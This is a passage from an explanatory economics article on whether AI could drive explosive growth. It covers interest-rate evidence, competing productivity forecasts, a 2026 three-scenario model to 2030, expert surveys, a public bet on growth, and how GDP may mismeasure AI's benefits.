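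The return on AI capital would be more informative. If the number of data centres rose tenfold and each new one still earned as much as the first, that would suggest returns were not diminishing. Economists would still have to separate out the effect of better chips and software, because technical progress also keeps returns from falling in the Solow model.

The scale of the spending does show what companies expect. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an attempt to infer the size of the expected boom from AI firms' investment plans, which requires strong assumptions about market power, the probability of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly. A firm might also invest heavily to take customers from its rivals, even if it doesn't expect the whole economy to grow faster.

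### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer another way to find out what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the household model from earlier, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

ρ + θg

where ρ is impatience, θ is aversion to uneven consumption and g is the expected growth of consumption. If households came to expect growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2, the rate would rise by 8 percentage points with a θ of one and by 16 with a θ of two. Trevor Chow and co-authors developed this argument in a 2025 paper that the Stanford lab cites.

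In Nordhaus's draft, interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. But in his own equations, output per unit of capital rises without limit and almost all output goes to the owners of capital, so the return on capital should rise.

Stanford's researchers use the yield on ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In July they described the yield as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. The lab's June version used the same words but rated the evidence as neutral rather than mild, so the yield was probably close to the line between the two ratings.

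A rise of 8 points would be unmistakable, and nothing like it had happened, so bond investors as a group were not confident that explosive growth would arrive within ten years. They might still have thought it possible. Suppose savers see a one-in-five chance that growth will jump to 15 percent a year in five years, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2 percent. In the same model, that chance would raise the ten-year rate by only about 1 point if θ is one, and 1.5 points if θ is two. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move rates that much. So can fear of a catastrophe, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings also save less.

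Investors could also be wrong. People certain that growth was about to explode could profit by borrowing at current rates, but a few of them would hardly move interest rates because the government bond market is so large.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Because AI's effects were still hard to see in the data, forecasts depended heavily on assumptions about how people would use it. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows how much by comparing two forecasts from 2024 that use the same formula:

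productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × cost saving per task × labour's share

Daron Acemoglu multiplied four inputs, 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, to get a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent and got 6.8 percent. Their result is about ten times as large as Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than about three times his.

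Korinek and colleagues built their September 2026 model around a similar calculation. In the model, AI can take over parts of the work of cognitive workers, such as managers, office staff and professionals, who make up 62 percent of employment. It does not directly affect the work of everyone else, including builders and electricians. Displaced cognitive workers take time to find other jobs, which raises unemployment. Investors supply more capital when its return rises.

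The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published the study. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
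| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Net return on capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The extreme scenario has a much higher capital share, rapid growth and a higher return on capital, which are all signs of a move towards AK conditions. The model's starting values imply that people were using AI for about 1.4 percent of all tasks in mid-2026, so reaching the scenario's 30 percent by 2030 would require a twentyfold rise in three and a half years.

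Much of the extra output depends on how quickly investors can add capital. If capital is hard to expand, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9 percent lower. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at today's return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage is 30 percent higher. The main version assumes that capital responds more strongly than historical saving rates imply, on the grounds that companies can finance computing equipment worldwide and build it within a year or two.

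The three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so the data for 2026 cannot show which is closest to the truth. They also stop at 2030 and leave out rapid progress in robotics, so none of them covers full automation.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how large people think AI's effects will be, and the model's estimate of current use draws on records of how people use Claude. But the study lists its inputs, and readers can change them in an online version. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also includes criticisms from outside economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated effects already visible, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

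In August 2026, Korinek's team also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Of those surveyed, 52 percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. But 40 percent said it would never make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and about 30 percent expected it to save no time even on tasks that suited it.

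The team estimated GDP growth by putting each person's answers into the model, because the survey did not ask people to predict GDP. The median result was a rise of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and half of the results fell between 3 and 19 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for this calculation, and the result depends on the model as well as on their opinions.

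### Economists and AI developers

Some prominent people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas collected several of their predictions in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

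They suggest starting from how rich people will be in 15 years and working back to a growth rate. Doubling output in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, while growth of 16.6 percent would multiply output by ten. This is why they consider their own baseline of 4 to 5 percent already very high. In their view, double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five things:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
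- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, so that human services or scarce materials do not become bottlenecks.
- Firms invest and find buyers for the extra output.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the economy's value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion and that AI's abilities will keep rising fast, but they doubt that all five conditions will hold. The first three largely repeat the limits discussed in earlier sections. The fifth is not strictly necessary, because growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario with almost no contribution from faster research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers can produce 30 percent growth with constant technology. A one-year burst is also easier to achieve than a decade of such growth, since partial automation can produce it.

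Moll has bet on his view against the philosopher William MacAskill. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays $40,000 if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033, and receives $10,000 if it doesn't. Three other people made similar bets at the same four-to-one odds. Growth in the extreme scenario would be just enough for MacAskill to win.

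At those odds, the bet is worth taking for someone who puts the probability above 20 percent, and for an opponent who puts it below. The 20 percent therefore lies between the two sides' estimates and is neither side's forecast. The bet is also less attractive to people who expect fast growth, because an extra dollar would be worth less to them if they had become much richer. MacAskill's winnings would go to charities working on AI safety and similar causes.

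The gap between the two professions is smaller in surveys than in these public predictions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expected 2.0 percent in the medium run. When asked to assume that AI would outperform people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts raised their forecast only to about 4 percent.

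Differing expectations about AI's abilities accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), so most of the disagreement is about how the economy would respond to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, respondents who doubted explosive growth said that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build and that businesses adopt new tools slowly. Others thought that rapid progress could reduce output, through war or because many people would stop working.

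Economists are also cautious because American growth has been steady since the nineteenth century. As Conversable Economist reports, Charles Jones points out that electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet transformed life without changing the long-run growth rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without inventions on this scale. This record is good evidence against expecting a jump in growth from any technology that helps workers, but none of these inventions could replace workers at most of their tasks.

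Moll and Imas think AI developers may extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed how people work. Economists could be making the opposite mistake, because they have spent their careers studying economies in which long-run growth hardly changed.

### What GDP can miss

AI could also make people better off without GDP showing it. Suppose lawyers write a million wills a year at $1,000 each, and AI then writes three million equally good ones at $10 each. Spending on wills falls from $1 billion to $30 million. If statisticians treat both kinds of will as the same product, they record a tripling of output. If they treat the AI-written wills as a new software service, they record a loss of almost all the old output and a small gain in software. Wills that people write with a chatbot they already pay for add nothing to GDP.

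Measured growth also depends on which year's prices statisticians use. A hypothetical economy produces 50 units of AI services and 50 units of housing, both at $1 a unit. Then output of AI services rises a hundredfold, their price falls to half a cent, and housing stays the same. Total output has risen about fiftyfold at the old prices but only 49 percent at the new ones, because the 5,000 units of AI services are now worth just $25.

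American statisticians average the two calculations and link the results for successive periods. If the change happened gradually, their method would show output rising almost sevenfold. This is a reasonable compromise, but each further improvement in AI services would add less to measured growth as their share of spending fell. Prices reflect what buyers would pay for one more unit, so GDP leaves out the much larger benefit people may get from the first few.

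New products cause a deeper problem, because nobody can say what they would have cost before they existed. Trammell explains that GDP measures prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions however rich they become. Otherwise, he argues, GDP growth and prosperity can diverge. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* adds that GDP has often risen along with other measures of welfare and productive capacity, but that theory does not guarantee this will continue. An economy could therefore transform people's lives while its measured growth stayed in single digits, in which case the fast-growth side would lose its bet.

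Faulty measurement is a less convincing explanation for why growth has not exploded so far. Rapidly multiplying machines would use a lot of electricity, which statisticians measure in kilowatt-hours regardless of the price of the machines' output. In mid-2026, American electricity generation was growing only slightly faster than its historical average.
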